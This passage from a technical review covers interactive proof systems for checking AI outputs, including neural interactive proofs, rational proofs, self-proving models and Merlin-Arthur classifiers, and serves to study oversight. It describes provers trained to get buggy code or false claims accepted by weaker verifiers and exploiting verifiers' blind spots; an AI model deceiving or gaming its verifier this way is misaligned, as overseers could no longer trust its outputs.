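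As in the ten-step game, their listener chooses between checking and rejecting everything. If a share δ of requests is justified, rejecting everything gives an error of δ, and checking one of two aspects at random gives an error of at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these errors is at most 1/3. With three checks out of ten, the same reasoning limits the error to about 0.41, which the verifier reaches at the break-even value of p.

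Glazer and Rubinstein find that the optimal rules they construct for finite problems are credible even if the listener has not committed to them, because the speaker has an optimal strategy that makes it worthwhile for the listener to follow the rule anyway. The same is true of random checking in the ten-step game at p = 0.7. If the prover places the flaw at random, no three steps are better to check than any others, and a proof that passes is true with probability 0.77, so the verifier has no reason to reject it.

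### When the speaker is the limited party

In *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012), the listener can verify nothing, but the speaker is limited in how it searches for acceptable answers. The listener announces a "codex", a set of conditions on the speaker's answers, and accepts any answers that satisfy it. A fully rational speaker would always find acceptable answers, true or not. The model's speaker instead starts from the true answers. If they break a condition, the speaker changes the answer that the condition concerns and checks whether the new set of answers satisfies the codex.

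In their example, a committee wants to hire people whose preferences among three plans are consistent, and asks each candidate to compare the plans in pairs. The codex accepts only rankings that put b first or last. Alice ranks the plans a, c, b and passes by telling the truth. Bob ranks them a, b, c, which breaks the condition "if you prefer a to b and a to c, you must prefer c to b". He passes by changing one answer and falsely claiming to prefer c to b. Carol's preferences are inconsistent, since she prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. The only condition she breaks requires her to prefer a to c, but changing that answer gives the ranking a, b, c, which the codex also rejects. The committee hires exactly the consistent candidates, although Bob lied.

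This codex is complete and sound against speakers who search for lies in this limited way, but it has no soundness against a speaker who tries every combination of answers. Glazer and Rubinstein ran a web experiment with game theory students, who knew that nobody could verify their answers. They designed one codex so that no one whose true answers failed could find passing answers by the model's procedure. Of the 26 people whose true answers passed, 81 percent submitted passing answers, as did 34 percent of the 100 people whose true answers failed.

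## Neural interactive proofs: verifiers that err, and verifiers of graded strength

A verifier that checks three random steps out of ten is not sound, but it accepts a correct proof more often than any false one. Theorem 2 assumes a verifier that never errs, so it doesn't cover this one. Hammond and Adam-Day concluded that the 2021 game need not lead to a valid proof system when the best available verifier makes some mistakes, and they proposed a different game. Their paper first appeared in December 2024, and they presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

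### A valid verifier that the 2021 game passes over

Their Proposition 1 relaxes this requirement by letting the verifier choose among its rules at random and sometimes accept a false claim. The prover still sends one message and doesn't randomize. According to the proposition, there is a game of this kind in which a valid protocol exists, but being a verifier-leading equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity.

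The example has four claims, numbered 0 to 3, and the odd ones are true. The prover sends a number from 0 to 3 and has three strategies. The verifier mixes three rules.

| Prover's strategy | Claim 0 (false) | Claim 1 (true) | Claim 2 (false) | Claim 3 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | sends 0 | sends 1 | sends 0 | sends 1 |
| P2 | sends 0 | sends 1 | sends 2 | sends 1 |
| P3 | sends 0 | sends 1 | sends 2 | sends 3 |

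| Verifier's rule | Message 0 | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| B | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| C | accept | accept | accept | accept |

(The paper's own table prints the messages of P1 the wrong way round. The ones above follow from its formula, which the proof uses.)

Suppose the verifier puts weight 5/8 on A and 3/8 on B. It always accepts message 1, which P1 sends for both true claims, so the completeness error is 0. For a false claim, the prover's best message is 2, which the verifier accepts with probability 5/8. The errors add up to 5/8, so P1 and this verifier form a valid proof system.

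However, they are not in equilibrium. Let claims 0, 1 and 2 each come up with probability a, and claim 3 with the remaining probability, 1 − 3a. Under the 2021 log loss, the prover's loss is 2a ln(8/3), or about 1.96a, with P1 but only 1.45a with P2, because message 2 is more convincing than message 0 for claim 2. The prover therefore switches to P2. The verifier would then want to change its strategy too, since weighting A and B equally lowers its loss from 1.45a to 1.39a. A protocol can thus be valid without being an equilibrium, so this half of the proposition holds.

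For the other half, Hammond and Adam-Day argue that if claim 3 is common enough, the verifier will sacrifice accuracy on the other claims to get it right. In the equilibrium they describe, the prover plays P3 and the verifier gives A and B a weight of b = 3a/2 each and puts the rest on C. They calculate a completeness error of 1 − 2b and a soundness error of 1 − b, which sum to 2 − 3b. When a is 2/9 or less, that sum is at least 1, so the equilibrium would not be valid.

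The strategies as printed don't support this step. The argument assumes that the verifier gets claim 3 wrong unless the prover plays P3, but P1 and P2 both send message 1 for claim 3, and all three rules accept message 1. The prover never does better with P3 than with P2, so the verifier has no reason to use C. Its best choice is to weight A and B equally, which is valid because it then accepts every true claim and accepts false ones at most half the time.

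The conclusion is nevertheless correct, as a smaller invented game shows. The game has one true claim, T, and two false ones, F and G. The proof of T passes checks 1 and 2. The best forgery for F passes only check 1, and the best forgery for G passes only check 2. The verifier has time for one check, and the prover replies after seeing the claim. If the verifier tosses a fair coin to choose the check, it always accepts T and accepts each false claim half the time, so its errors add up to 1/2.

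Now suppose that F makes up 60 percent of claims, and T and G 20 percent each. The fair coin gives the verifier an average log loss of 0.55. Running check 2 half the time and otherwise rejecting the proof unread halves this to 0.28, and no other mixture does better. This verifier always rejects F, but it accepts T and G half the time each. Its errors add up to 1, so it isn't valid, even though a valid verifier was available. F is so common that rejecting it every time lowers the average loss more than telling T from G would.

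### Adding the two worst errors

In Hammond and Adam-Day's neural interactive proof (nip) game, the prover and verifier take turns sending messages until the verifier decides, so the verifier can ask questions and follow up on the answers. With an unbounded prover and a randomized polynomial-time verifier, this extends the problems the game can cover from NP to PSPACE.

The second change is to the losses. Let ε_c be the verifier's highest probability of rejecting a true claim, and ε_s its highest probability of accepting a false one.

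- **Verifier's loss:** ε_c + ε_s.
- **Prover's loss:** ε_c − ε_s.

The players still disagree only about false claims, but neither player's loss depends on how likely a claim is to come up, so a common claim like F can no longer outweigh the rest. In the game with T, F and G, the verifier now prefers tossing a coin, which has a loss of 1/2, to mostly rejecting, which has a loss of 1.

Hammond and Adam-Day's Theorem 1 states that if a problem has a valid proof system, then a pair of strategies in the nip game is a valid proof system if and only if it is an approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. "Approximate" means that each player comes within some tolerance of its best loss. They set the verifier's tolerance to the gap between 1 and the best loss the verifier can guarantee, so its loss must be below 1, which is also the condition for validity. The theorem therefore adds less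 to the definition than it seems to. It does not distinguish a verifier whose errors add up to 0.99 from one that makes no errors.

The theorem no longer requires the verifier class to contain a perfect rule, but the class must still contain one whose error rates on true and false claims add up to less than 1. This is a much weaker form of realizability. In the ten-step example, accepting the proofs that pass three random checks gives a total error of 0 + 0.7 = 0.7, while rejecting everything gives 1 + 0 = 1. By this measure, checking is better for every share p of true claims. With the format that makes half the steps of a false proof false, the total error of checking falls to 1/12.

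A verifier that always checks the same three steps does not meet even the weaker assumption. It accepts a proof with a flaw in step 7 as often as a correct one, so its loss is at least 1 under any rule.

Ignoring the base rate can lead to more errors. At p = 0.3, accepting what passes is still wrong more often than rejecting everything, so a designer who knows p and can rely on it may reasonably prefer to reject everything. The worst-case loss makes more sense if the prover can influence which claims come up, since it could then make false claims of the kind the verifier handles worst.

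The worst-case loss also doesn't reflect how often a verifier errs. A verifier that accepts every good proof and rejects all but one false proof has a loss of 1, the same as a verifier that rejects everything. In a space as large as all Python programs, a learned verifier will almost certainly accept at least one false proof.

### Training for the worst case

Training data can show a verifier's average error, but the nip loss depends on the worst claim in the whole space, which may not be in the data. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which minimizing the average error is enough. The worst error on the data must be close to the worst error overall, and a verifier trained to minimize average error must do nearly as well on the worst training example as one trained to minimize that worst error. They give one case that meets the first condition, where errors change only gradually between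 similar inputs. Code does not fit this case, because changing one character can make a correct program wrong.

Their alternative is a third player, an adversary that picks the true claim and the false claim on which the verifier does worst. The equilibria of this game match those of the original if the verifier commits first, the prover second and the adversary last. The adversary must be able to find the worst claims in the whole space of claims, which may be as hard as the original problem.

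Training the verifier as the leader is also as computationally demanding here as in the 2021 game. The exact method inverts a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the prover, which is infeasible for a large network. One way to approximate it is to update the prover much faster than the verifier. Presenting the work in April 2025, Hammond and Adam-Day said that these equilibria were challenging to reach and that training algorithms still needed much improvement. Their experiments used simpler methods, so they test how useful the conversations are to a verifier more than they test Theorem 1.

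### Graph isomorphism with stronger and weaker verifiers

In the first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs (networks of points and lines) were the same apart from the numbering of their points. Hammond and Adam-Day generated 10,000 pairs of random graphs with 7 to 11 points each. This task let them set the verifier's strength on a known scale, the Weisfeiler-Leman test.

The test starts by giving every point in both graphs the same colour. In each round, it recolours every point according to its current colour and the colours of its neighbours, then counts the points of each colour. If the counts differ between the graphs, the graphs are different. The first round separates graphs whose points have different numbers of neighbours, and later rounds detect differences further from each point. The test never separates some pairs of different graphs. For example, a ring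 of six points and a pair of separate triangles have the same colour counts in every round, because every point in both has two neighbours.

Each layer of a graph neural network similarly updates a point using information from its neighbours, so a network with two layers can distinguish no more graphs than two rounds of the test can. In the standard setup, the verifier had two such layers and the prover had five. Half of the pairs were the same graph renumbered. Of the rest, a tenth needed one round to separate, a fifth needed two, and the others needed more. A two-layer verifier working alone could therefore be right about at most 65 percent of pairs, since the other 35 percent were different graphs that it would have to treat as matching.

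The verifier can do better by naming points in one graph and asking the prover for the corresponding points in the other. For the ring and the triangles, it could ask about three points in a row along the ring. The two end points are not neighbours, but in a triangle every point is a neighbour of both others. If the prover answers with the three points of one triangle, the verifier sees a link that the ring lacks, and if the prover picks points from both triangles, at least one of the links between neighbours is missing. Checking a few answers takes much less work than finding the whole correspondence.

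With the nip protocol, verifiers learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. The 2021 single-message game, debate, and a version of nip with two provers that cannot talk to each other brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task. A verifier that sends no messages cannot ask about a point, and the questioning strategy is harder to learn with two provers. The comparison therefore shows that asking questions helps on this task, but gives little reason to rank the protocols in general.

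They then varied the width of the verifier's network and its number of layers, and compared a trained prover with one that sent random messages. Only the larger verifiers solved the task. The trained prover helped most when the verifier could not solve the task alone but could learn to solve it by questioning the prover. This is the clearest experimental sign so far that a verifier needs some minimum strength before a prover can help it. Adding layers to the verifier did not help in the other protocols, which suggests that extra capacity is of little use if the protocol prevents the verifier from making the necessary check.

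The minimum strength here is what the verifier needs to be accurate against the prover that trained alongside it. Near-perfect accuracy is only weak evidence of soundness without attacks on the frozen verifier like those of 2021. The verifier may also need a certain amount of data to learn the check, since accuracy rose abruptly when the dataset reached 10,000 pairs.

### Finding bugs with a stronger model's help

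In the second experiment, language models worked on a more realistic problem, deciding whether a Python program does what its description asks. Hammond and Adam-Day took programming problems from APPS, a public collection with human-written solutions and automatic tests. For each of 4,877 problems, they used one correct solution and one into which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug. They kept a buggy program only if it was still valid Python and failed at least one test. The median edit changed seven characters.

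The provers were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the verifiers were copies of the smaller GPT-4o-mini. In the nip protocol, the prover was instructed to get the program accepted whether or not it was correct. The verifier was told that there was a 50 percent chance of a bug, and it could ask a limited number of questions before deciding. Both models trained for eight rounds of expert iteration. In each round, the models played the game, and the researchers fine-tuned fresh copies of each model on all the conversations so far in which that model had earned a reward.

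Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained to judge the code alone. Accuracy improved most with nip and its two-prover version, by about 11 percent. Even before training, the verifier was more accurate at all three APPS difficulty levels when it could question the prover.

The 11 percent gain depends partly on a weak baseline. Both the verifier working alone and the verifier in debate tended to reject too often. Expert iteration made this worse because it trained only on conversations in which the verifier had guessed correctly. A verifier that rarely accepted had few correct acceptances to train on, so each round trained it to accept even less often. Hammond and Adam-Day corrected for this by replacing the verifier's guess with the right answer in some conversations, starting at 80 percent and decreasing to none. The lone verifier then became much more accurate, while average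 accuracy in the other protocols changed little, rising in some and falling in others. A better-trained verifier would therefore have gained less from the prover than the first comparison suggests.

Another difficulty with debate on this task is that arguing for rejection is easier than arguing for acceptance. The prover arguing that the program is incorrect only has to point to one bad line, while the prover arguing that it is correct has to defend every line. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that this is why the verifier in debate rejected so often.

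To estimate worst-case performance, they ran the trained models ten times on each test program and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols had clearly fewer such programs than the lone verifier, and the two-prover version of nip had the fewest. With the corrected training, the number fell for every protocol, especially for debate. This count is a useful measure of how common blind spots are, but the nip loss is stricter, because a single buggy program that the verifier always accepts raises the loss to 1, however rare such programs are.

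The verifier's task was also easier than in the ten-step game, where the prover wrote the proof and could hide the flaw where the verifier was least likely to look. In this experiment GPT-4o-mini had already placed the bug, and the prover could only discuss code it hadn't written. The prover's instructions didn't say whether there was a bug, so it may often have defended a faulty program that it had misjudged as correct. A prover that wrote the program and could predict the verifier's mistakes could mislead it more often. The models also date from 2024, and the size of the gain may be quite different for a newer pair with a wider or narrower gap in ability.

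### Later work on the same question

Kim and Lee's February 2026 theorem returns to the stronger assumption that the verifier classifies everything correctly. In their game, one model rewrites the solver's answer as a checkable proof, and a "sneaky translator" writes convincing proofs of wrong answers. They give the sneaky translator the correct answer so that it knows which answer to avoid without having to solve the problem.

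Other researchers have used the prover-verifier conversation without the equilibrium. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), language models with no further training play prover and verifier to decide whether to report an answer or abstain. The paper names *Neural Interactive Proofs* as the closest comparison and acknowledges that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs do not carry over. A verifier that can abstain doesn't have to accept or reject every doubtful case, but its confidence is still only as reliable as its ability to recognize a bad argument.

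A method can also require worst-case guarantees only where they matter most. Zhang and colleagues describe Self-Proving Models, a 2025 method by Amit and colleagues, in which a model learns to prove its answers to a fixed, hand-written verifier. Soundness has to hold against every prover, but the model's success at proving correct answers is measured only on average over a distribution of inputs. If the model fails to prove a correct answer, the user goes without one, but the chance that the verifier accepts a false answer stays within its stated error. This guarantee depends on people writing the verifier, so the method works only for problems where someone already knows how to check a proof.

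## Rational proofs: paying a prover whose answer the verifier cannot check

In every game so far, the prover gains when the verifier accepts its claim, so the verifier needs some way to recognize false claims. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) removes this need by changing how the prover is rewarded. The verifier accepts the prover's answer without checking it, then runs a short random test and pays the prover an amount that depends on the answer and the test result. Only the correct answer earns the highest payment on average, so a prover that cares only about money will give it.

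Once this verifier has committed to the payment rule, the prover's best reply is the truth, so the verifier-leading equilibrium is honest even though the verifier cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. The verifier isn't sound in the ordinary sense, because a prover that didn't care about payment could give a wrong answer undetected.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule sets a forecaster's payment based on the reported probabilities and the outcome. The rule is proper if reporting the true probabilities maximizes the expected payment, and strictly proper if no other report achieves that maximum.

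Some plausible payment rules are not proper. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability q of rain and receives q if it rains and 1 − q if it stays dry. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns 0.58 on average, while reporting 1 earns 0.7, so the forecaster exaggerates. Brier's rule, which Azar and Micali use, prevents this by penalizing the square of the error. Up to a change of scale, the payment is 1 − (q − b)², where b is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't.

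### Counting satisfying assignments

Azar and Micali apply this rule to a question that doesn't involve chance: how many assignments make a logical formula true. The prover reports q, the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. The verifier picks one assignment at random and sets b = 1 if it satisfies the formula and b = 0 if it doesn't. The verifier then pays the prover 1 − (q − b)².

Let p be the true fraction. Since b is 1 with probability p, the expected payment is

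1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when q = p, so the prover earns the most by reporting the true fraction and loses d² if the report is off by d.

The three-letter formula from the start of the report has eight assignments, and two of them satisfy it, so p = 1/4. An honest prover receives 7/16 if the verifier picks a satisfying assignment and 15/16 otherwise, for an average of 0.8125. A prover that reports 1/2 always receives 0.75, which is 0.0625 less than the honest average. This difference is the square of its error of 1/4.

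The verifier's work grows only in proportion to the length of the formula, even when there are 2^300 assignments to count. If the count is zero, the verifier also learns that the formula is unsatisfiable without needing a separate proof. Azar and Micali show that a single message from the prover is enough for every problem in #P, the class of problems that ask how many solutions pass a polynomial-time check. With polynomially many rounds, rational proofs cover PSPACE, as ordinary interactive proofs do. Paying the prover therefore reduces the number of rounds and the amount of checking, but it doesn't extend the range of problems when the number of rounds can grow with the input.

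### How small the incentive becomes

A formula with 20 variables has 1,048,576 assignments. A prover that miscounts by one is off by 2^−20 and loses 2^−40 (about 9 × 10^−13) of the maximum payment. For that mistake to cost one cent on average, the maximum payment would have to be about $11 billion.

Testing more assignments doesn't strengthen the incentive. If the verifier tests 1,000 and pays the average of the 1,000 payments, the payment varies less, but the prover's expected loss is still d². With that many tests, the verifier could also estimate the fraction without a prover, usually to within about 3 percentage points. It needs the prover for greater precision, but the incentive is weakest against errors that small.

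The prover may also decide that computing the exact answer is not worth the effort. If it checks 1,000 random assignments and reports the fraction that work, its payment is on average at most 0.00025 lower than if it had checked all 1,048,576. A prover that values the saved effort more than that will report the estimate.

### The utility gap

In *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2016) note that Azar and Micali's prover must respond to exponentially small losses. They measure the strength of the incentive by the utility gap. When payments are limited to a fixed range, a protocol has a utility gap of u if every strategy that leads the verifier to the wrong final answer loses more than 1/u in expected payment, so a smaller u means a stronger incentive. An exponential gap is the weakest guarantee, and a constant gap ensures that the loss doesn't shrink as the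 input grows.

This definition counts only losses from wrong final answers. In 2013, Azar and Micali had required a noticeable loss after any deviation, even a harmless one, but their own protocol did not meet this requirement.

Suppose the verifier wants to know whether at least half of the assignments satisfy the 20-variable formula. If 70 percent do, a prover must report less than half to mislead the verifier, which costs the prover more than 0.04. If exactly half do, undercounting by one changes the answer and costs only 2^−40. The gap has to hold for every formula, so here it is exponentially small.

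A verifier that can check proofs of "yes" answers can create a much stronger incentive. For satisfiability, it can pay 1 for a satisfying assignment, 1/2 for the answer "unsatisfiable" and 0 for an assignment that fails the check. Either wrong answer loses the prover at least 1/2. The verifier believes the answer "unsatisfiable" without proof, because the prover would have earned more by giving a satisfying assignment if one existed. This inference fails if an assignment exists but the prover could not find it.

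Chen and colleagues use the same payments but replace the assignment with an interactive proof. A false "yes" passes with probability at most 1/3, so it earns at most 1/3 on average, while "no" would have earned 1/2. With two provers that cannot talk to each other, this covers NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may take exponential time to check. The large incentive comes from the proof's ordinary soundness, since the verifier checks every "yes". Chen and colleagues also give a scoring-rule protocol for these problems that requires much less work from the verifier, but under it a wrong answer may reduce the expected payment by only an exponentially small amount. They leave open whether one protocol could make that loss noticeable while requiring nearly as little work from the verifier.

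### Payment and acceptance

*Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) explains when a rational proof can become an ordinary one. The verifier replaces a payment of R, where R is between 0 and 1, with a payment of 1 made with probability R (up to a small rounding error) and nothing otherwise. It accepts when it pays 1, so the probability of acceptance equals the expected payment. This gives an ordinary proof system if the best expected payment for every true claim is noticeably higher than the best for any false one.

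The counting protocol doesn't meet this condition. An honest prover earns 1 − p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.91 whether 10 or 90 percent of assignments satisfy the formula. The claim "at least half the assignments satisfy the formula" is false in the first case and true in the second, so a high payment isn't evidence that the claim is true. The scoring rule makes the truth pay more than a lie about the same formula, but a sound verifier must treat true and false claims differently.

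### What small verifiers can decide with a large incentive

Chen and colleagues also ask what a verifier with very little time or memory can learn while still making a wrong answer expensive for the prover. A logarithmic-time verifier can take only about as many steps as the logarithm of the input's length, up to a constant factor, so it can jump to any position in the input but cannot read all of it. A logarithmic-space verifier has similarly limited memory and randomness but may run for polynomial time. In the table, "NP questions" are yes-or-no questions from the class NP, and asking them in parallel means no question depends on the answer to another.

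| Verifier | Communication | Smallest loss for a wrong answer | Problems it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic time | A constant number of bits, with one or more provers | 1/polynomial | Those that shallow circuits of threshold gates can solve, such as integer division |
| Logarithmic time | Logarithmically many bits with two provers, or polynomially many with one | 1/polynomial | Those that polynomially many parallel NP questions can settle, such as finding the largest clique in a network |
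| Logarithmic space and randomness | One message of polynomial length from one prover | 1/γ | Those that about γ parallel NP questions can settle |

In the last row, the incentive to be honest shrinks as the number of questions grows. The prover answers all γ questions in one message, and the verifier applies the satisfiability payments to each answer and pays the average. With ten questions, a lie about one of them costs the prover a tenth of what it would cost if that question were asked alone. Chen and colleagues prove that no other payment scheme can reduce this dilution by more than a constant factor. If lying must cost the prover at least a constant amount, this verifier can therefore handle only problems that a constant number of NP questions can settle, which still include some optimization problems.

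A logarithmic-time verifier has more trouble because the right answer can depend on a part of the input that the verifier is unlikely to read. All the rational proofs known for such verifiers in 2018 had polynomial gaps.

### Several questions and several provers

When a verifier asks one prover a series of questions, the prover may lie early if the lie leads to more profitable questions later. Azar and Micali prevent this by making all later payments total less than the smallest loss from lying on the current question. In the 20-variable example, this means multiplying the second payment by about 2^−40, so a miscount of one in the second answer costs the prover only about 2^−80.

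With several provers, the verifier can cross-check answers. In the 2016 model, the provers agree on a plan beforehand and try to maximize their total payment, but they cannot communicate once the questions start. Two such provers can do whatever a larger team can. One writes out the whole conversation the larger team would have had with the verifier. The verifier then picks one message from it at random and asks the other prover for that message. If the two versions differ, the verifier imposes a fine.

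Which problems a polynomial-time verifier can decide with this team depends on the gap. If exponentially small losses are enough to motivate the provers, the verifier can decide every problem solvable in exponential time with parallel queries to an NP oracle. If a wrong answer must reduce the provers' payment by at least 1/polynomial, the verifier can decide every problem solvable in polynomial time with parallel queries to a NEXP oracle.

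*Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2019) then lets each prover maximize its own payment. With a constant or an exponential gap, the verifier can decide exactly the same problems as it can with cooperating provers. With a polynomial gap, it can decide at least as many and possibly more, because each NEXP question may now depend on the answers to earlier ones. Cooperating provers could accept less for one question to steer the verifier towards better-paid ones, but provers paid separately have no reason to.

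In their protocol, the first prover commits to answers for all the questions. The verifier picks one question at random and asks two other provers, who receive their own payments for answering correctly. The first prover receives 1 if its answer matches theirs and 0 if it doesn't. With ten questions, one wrong answer lowers its expected payment by 0.1.

The two other provers always receive equal payments and could settle into a poor equilibrium, much like the babbling equilibrium of the 2021 game. Chen and colleagues' definition of equilibrium excludes such outcomes. In each self-contained part of the game, it allows only equilibria that are at least as good as any alternative for every prover acting there. Their honesty result therefore assumes that the provers coordinate well.

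### What the guarantee needs from the prover

The prover must maximize its expected payment exactly and have no other stake in the answer. If it would gain even a billionth of the maximum payment from having the verifier believe a count that is too high, then in the 20-variable example it could overstate the count by 33 assignments and still profit. A prover that wants its claims accepted, like those in the earlier games, has a much larger stake.

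The prover must also care only about the average payment. In the three-letter example, a sufficiently risk-averse prover would prefer the certain 0.75 from reporting 1/2 to the truthful report's payment, which is higher on average but varies. Paying a fixed prize by lottery, as in the conversion to an ordinary proof, would largely solve this problem, because the prover would then want only the best chance of winning.

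Finally, the prover must be able to find the answer. Azar and Micali assume it always can, and leave open how a verifier could tell a knowledgeable prover from one with limited computing power.

### What the verifier must be able to compute

The verifier needs a random test whose probabilities reveal the answer, but it doesn't need a complete and sound checking rule. Paying the prover does not correct a bias in the test, because the prover earns most by predicting the test's results, including its errors. If the verifier evaluates assignments wrongly 5 percent of the time, the best report for a true fraction of 0.25 is 0.275. If b recorded a judge's opinion instead of a fact, the same rule would reward accurate predictions of that opinion.

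The verifier must also compute the payment correctly. Azar and Micali give the correct payment rule in their protocol, but a later line in their paper omits a factor of 2. Under that version of the rule, if a formula is unsatisfiable, a prover would earn the most by reporting that a quarter of the assignments satisfy it.

Even the correct rule can take too much computation when the test has many possible outcomes, because Brier's rule sums over all of them. A logarithmic rule needs only the probability reported for the outcome that occurred, but its penalties are unbounded, so no fixed budget covers them. Azar and Micali report a bounded, strictly proper rule that avoids both problems by looking up cumulative probabilities. The number of lookups grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes.

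The prover must trust the verifier to run the test fairly. Inasawa and Yasunaga (2017), in *Rational Proofs against Rational Verifiers*, study a verifier that may break the protocol to pay less. In the counting game, a verifier that could choose the outcome would always pay the smaller of 1 − q² and 1 − (1 − q)². The prover would then do best to report 1/2 for every formula, so the verifier would learn nothing from its answers.

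## Verifiers sound by construction, and verifiers whose errors are measured

Payment keeps a prover honest only if the prover has no other stake in its answer. When the prover wants its claims accepted, the verifier must be able to recognize false ones, and the 2021 equilibrium theorem assumes that it can. Two lines of work replace this assumption. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues start with a verifier already proved sound and train only the prover. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022), Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues also train the verifier, measure how often it errs, and derive a guarantee from those measurements.

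### Self-proving models

If a language model scores 90 percent on an algebra benchmark, a student still can't tell whether its answer to a particular question is right. A self-proving model answers the question and then proves to a verification program that the answer is correct.

The definition starts with a verifier written by hand for a task in which every question has one correct answer. The verifier must be complete and have a soundness error of at most s on every question, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's code.

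A model's verifiability is the probability that it answers a randomly drawn question and convinces the verifier that the answer is correct. Amit and colleagues call a model β-self-proving if this probability is at least β. Such a model answers at least a fraction β − s of questions correctly, because the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.

A small soundness error s doesn't guarantee that most accepted answers are right. If s is 1 percent and a model proves the correct answer to only 1 percent of questions, up to half of the answers that pass could be wrong. The verifier in the experiment avoids this problem because its soundness error is zero.

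### Proving a greatest common divisor

The task is to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. The prover sends a claimed divisor y and two integers, called Bézout coefficients. The verifier multiplies each input by its coefficient and adds the products. It accepts if the sum is y and y divides both inputs.

The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, with Bézout coefficients 1 and −1. The verifier computes 212 − 159 = 53, then confirms that 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.

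Both checks are necessary. A prover that claims 1 passes the division check, since 1 divides everything. It fails the sum check because 53 divides both inputs, so any sum of their multiples is a multiple of 53 and can't equal 1. A prover that claims 106 can pass the sum check with coefficients 2 and −2, because 424 − 318 = 106, but it fails the division check because 106 does not divide 159. In general, a positive y that divides both inputs can't exceed their greatest common divisor. If y is also a sum of their multiples, it must be a multiple of that divisor, so only the correct answer passes both checks.

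Finding the coefficients can take more work than checking them. For 46 and 39, Euclid's algorithm divides repeatedly and leaves remainders of 7, 4, 3 and 1. Working backwards from these gives coefficients of −11 and 13, and the verifier only has to confirm that 13 × 39 − 11 × 46 = 507 − 506 = 1.

### Two ways to train the prover

Transcript Learning trains the model to imitate conversations that the verifier has accepted. For the divisor task, each training example contains the two inputs, the answer and the coefficients. An honest prover can generate these examples if it runs fast enough. Otherwise, the designer can sometimes choose the solution first and construct the input from it. For example, factoring p − 1 for a large prime p is hard, but the designer can multiply chosen primes, add 1 and test whether the result is prime.

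Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning produces a nearly perfect self-proving model under certain conditions. The number of examples their bound requires grows with the square of the proof's length. The theorem assumes a concave training objective, which neural networks don't generally have. It also makes another realizability assumption, this time about the prover, that some setting of the model's parameters lets it prove nearly every answer. If that assumption fails, the user gets fewer proofs, but the verifier is still sound.

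Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback needs no example proofs. The model generates an answer and a proof, the verifier checks them, and the training algorithm reinforces the outputs that pass. A model that never produces an acceptable proof gets no training signal, so the method only works if the model already succeeds some of the time.

They trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

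| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None attempted |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain Transcript Learning, the model gave a correct answer without a valid proof for 38.5 percent of pairs, so a user who trusted only proved answers would have discarded them. Adding the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to the training examples reduced that share to 2.6 percent. The model also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than its training examples contained, so it did more than copy those steps.

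The gain from verifier feedback is less certain because the paper gives the starting point as 40 percent in one passage and 48 percent in another, while the table of results suggests 60.3 percent. The method was also slow. Its single run took a month and four days, compared with about 75 minutes for each run with intermediate steps.

A verifier could easily compute these divisors itself, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to write proofs, but not that the verifier needs them.

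### What the fixed verifier guarantees, and for which tasks

The guarantee doesn't depend on what the prover learns. Training a prover against a learned verifier can teach it to exploit the verifier's errors, but with the Bézout verifier, a prover can get more proofs accepted only by proving more correct answers. The same two checks apply to a model trained to deceive or one far more capable than its designers expected.

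Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a widely used way to train large language models, as an implementation of their second method. The guarantee applies to this training only if the program that issues the reward is sound for the task. A program that runs a few tests on code will also reward faulty code that passes those tests.

The approach requires a task with a known proof system. In principle this includes every yes-or-no problem in PSPACE, but the honest prover may need far too much time. Doubly-efficient interactive proofs restrict the honest prover to polynomial time and the verifier to nearly linear time. Researchers have constructed them for problems that small, shallow circuits can solve, roughly the computations that split well into parallel parts. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes using these proofs for AI safety. The soundness error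 can be 2^−σ for any chosen whole number σ, so σ = 40 makes it at most about one in a trillion, even against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power.

Someone must still express the task as a precise computation, and nobody knows how to do that for "is this a good policy?" Current training methods also require a separate model for each task. For tasks they can't express precisely, designers have to consider verifiers that learn from examples and make mistakes.

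### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Zhang and colleagues ask whether a guarantee bounds false acceptance for every prover strategy or only average error over a distribution of tasks. Wäldchen and colleagues begin with average error. They study classifiers that must base each decision on a small part of the input, called a feature, such as a few pixels of an image. They note that for many such problems, no strategy is perfectly complete and sound when the feature must be small.

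Two provers, Merlin and Morgana, each choose a feature from the input to send to the verifier, Arthur. Arthur sees only the feature, not who sent it, and either names a class or answers "don't know". Merlin tries to get him to name the correct class, while Morgana tries to get him to name a wrong one.

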